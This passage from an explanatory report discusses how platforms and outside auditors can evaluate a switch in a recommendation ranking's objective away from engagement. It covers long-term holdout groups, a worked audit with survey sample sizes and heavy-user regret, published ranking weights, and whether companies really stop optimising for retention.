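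Staff should also decide before launch what result would count against the objective. Otherwise they may mistake luck for success. If they run separate trials of ten changes that make no difference, the best result will on average be about one and a half standard errors above zero. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes a remedy called experiment splitting, in which the platform uses part of its data to pick the best change and the rest to estimate its effect. Suppose staff on the video platform also agree to withdraw the new ranking from heavy users if regret among them rises by more than 1%.

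### After launch

To measure the new ranking's effects, the platform has to keep some randomly chosen users on the old one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that short tests usually show the correct direction of an effect. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

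The exceptions include changes to content quality, and replacing the objective is likely to change quality. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. Facebook removed some quality rules for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

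A short test can also badly misjudge the size of an effect even when it gets the direction right. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final level exponentially, a two-week test shows only about 28% of it. After a seven-day test at Kuaishou, Li and colleagues concluded that their method leads to "sustained user value", but a week is too short to establish that.

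Moehring and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new rankings for at least 12 months, starting a new group each year and publishing the results. The platform would report how many people in each group still use it daily after one, six and twelve months, what they say about their experience, and some measures of harm or benefit, such as well-being. An independent auditor should inspect both versions of the system, because a company could make the new ranking look good by neglecting the old one, for instance by no longer retraining its models.

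The recommended comparison group gets almost none of the changes the platform makes that year, so comparing it with other users measures the combined effect of all those changes. To isolate the effect of the new objective, the platform also needs a group that keeps the old objective but gets every other change. Neither comparison can measure how creators respond, because both groups see posts by people who are now writing for the new ranking. To study creators' response, the platform could launch in some countries before others, or pay independent raters to judge a random sample of new posts every few months.

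The platform should ask users in each group questions it hasn't used to train the ranking or choose between versions of it, surveying some users immediately and others after a delay. It should also check how effects differ among users, since Cunningham and colleagues warn that an apparent 1% change for all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Heavy users need particular attention because they may want different things. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* describes a survey in which Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

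### A worked audit

After six months, the invented video platform has these results:

| Measure | Old ranking | New ranking | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of views that users would call worth their time | 50% | 53% | +6% |
| Users who say a week later that they would spend the time the same way again | 40% | 40.4% | +1% |
| Heaviest 1% of users who regret much of their time on the app | 30% | 30.9% | +3% |

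The 6% rise in satisfaction that the company may want to announce is a forecast by its own model. The 1% rise comes from users' answers and is more informative, but it would be hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, from 40% to 40.4%, the platform needs about 235,000 answers from each group. At Kuaishou's response rate of under 2%, it would have to show the survey about 12 million times in each group.

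A 1% rise in user satisfaction may be a respectable result for a new objective. Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes move overall satisfaction too little for platforms to detect reliably. Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018 raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%. That objective also rewarded posts that started quarrels, so a small average gain doesn't prove that an objective is sound.

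The gap between 6% and 1% could have several causes. To tell them apart, the platform can ask randomly chosen users both the training question and the unused question, some right after a video and others a week later.

| What the platform finds | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers to the training question rise by much less than 6%, even straight after the video | The ranking is selecting videos that the model overrates | Retrain the model on fresh answers |
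| They rise by 6% straight after the video but by 1% a week later | People enjoy the videos but think less of them afterwards | Train on delayed answers |
| They rise by 6% at both times, while the unused question rises by 1% at both times | The questions measure different things | Decide which is closer to what staff wrote down before launch |

The rise in regret may be due to chance. Of 235,000 respondents chosen at random, only about 2,350 would be among the heaviest 1% of users. With so few, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points, nearly three times the measured change of 0.9 points. The platform needs about 41,000 answers from heavy users in each group to detect such a change reliably, which is why Moehring and colleagues recommend adding more heavy users to the comparison.

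If the rise in regret among heavy users is real, the auditor should check when the platform decided who counts as a heavy user. Suppose it counts everyone who watches for more than three hours a day, and that 3,000 of 10,000 such people, or 30%, regret their time under the old ranking. The new ranking pushes another 500 people past three hours, and 240 of them regret it. Regret among heavy users is now 3,240 out of 10,500, or 30.9%, although none of the original 10,000 has changed their mind. The new ranking has still done harm, but to the people it turned into heavy users. Classifying users by how much they watched before launch distinguishes this from a rise in regret among people who were already heavy users.

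If people who were already heavy users regret more, they may be watching for longer or watching worse videos. To find out which, the platform could turn off autoplay after half an hour for a random half of them, without changing the ranking. If that half's regret returns to its old level, the problem is mainly how long they watch. If it doesn't, the platform should ask them which videos they regret and look for what those videos have in common.

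If the platform collected enough answers, the new ranking has helped the average user slightly and probably made things worse for some of the heaviest users. Under the rule staff set before launch, heavy users go back to the old ranking until further tests explain the rise. Without that rule, the company could easily have dismissed a 3% change in 1% of its users.

### What platforms do and what outsiders can see

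Few companies are known to check their rankings this thoroughly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute finds that most platforms keep no comparison group for longer than a quarter. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that run some tests of single features for three months or more. Netflix regularly keeps a small share of members on older versions of its personalization, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), but its system optimizes for plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for retention. Meta has published results from users who went years without advertisements, and Twitter has published results from users who went years without personalized feeds.

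Published code lets outsiders see the ranking formula, but the weights in it can mislead. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like in the weights X published in August 2026. If the predicted chance of a like varies 20 times as much between posts as the predicted chance of copying the link, copying affects the order only about twice as much as liking. A platform could also shrink the weight on watch time to a sixtieth, without changing the ranking, by measuring in seconds instead of minutes. Moehring and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying each weight by how much its signal typically varies.

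Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is what X runs. Elon Musk promised to let independent reviewers check this, but X had named none by 25 July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任* (2026). Community Notes is easier to check, because researchers can recalculate its scores from the public ratings. They would need private user data to do the same for the main feed.

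Browser extensions show what people actually receive. Researchers can also use them to ask people their own questions after a delay or, as in the five-ranker trial, to reorder the feed. Extensions don't capture the phone app, the platform's predictions or the posts it rejected, but they can help test whether a platform keeps its promises. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how Facebook has begun letting users add or remove interests in plain language. Volunteers could remove a topic and count how often it returns.

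Outsiders can test much more on open networks such as Bluesky, because they can choose a feed's objective and keep a comparison group for as long as they like. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, a news recommender called POPROX that researchers run for continuing users, whom they survey regularly. Its designers know of little or no published research on how long a change takes to affect users' experience, or how long the effect lasts. Such projects can show whether an objective works in principle, but not how Facebook or TikTok applies it.

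Some checks need no access to a platform's data or systems. Regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people regularly about their experiences online, and Moehring and colleagues propose using outside surveys of regret to check platforms' claims. These surveys can show that many users regret their time on an app, but they can't easily separate the effect of its ranking from the effect of everything else about the app.

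### Why the platform keeps the measure

An audit can show that a measure correlates with users' considered judgement, but it can't show on its own why the platform keeps using that measure. A company that cared only about return visits could pass every test described here, as long as satisfied users kept coming back.

Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at Instagram, write in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that Instagram's ranking aims "to create user value" and not to keep people on the platform as long as possible. They also argue that companies must think beyond engagement if they want their platforms to last. Both statements may be sincere, but we can't tell from them what Instagram would do if user value and retention conflicted.

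Records of such conflicts would be better evidence. An auditor could ask for every experiment in which users' delayed survey answers improved while return visits fell, and check which versions the company launched. If it always chose the version with more return visits, the survey had little independent influence. A 2024 Minnesota law requires platforms to disclose experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects, which could help outsiders find these cases.

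Accepting a loss for a few months isn't enough to show that a company has replaced engagement as its objective. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes how Facebook spent a year testing a version that sent only a few notifications. Use fell at first and then rose above its previous level. The team had persisted because it had a hunch that satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so it was partly betting on retention. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies may also accept losses to please advertisers, regulators, app stores or the press.

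The most convincing case of replacing engagement would be a company that kept its new ranking because users said their time was better spent, even after a year-long comparison showed that the ranking had permanently lowered return visits. The company would also have faced no outside pressure to keep it. Staff targets would help show whether the decision was likely to last. If engineers still lost their bonuses when visits fell, they would have a strong incentive to find reasons to reverse it.
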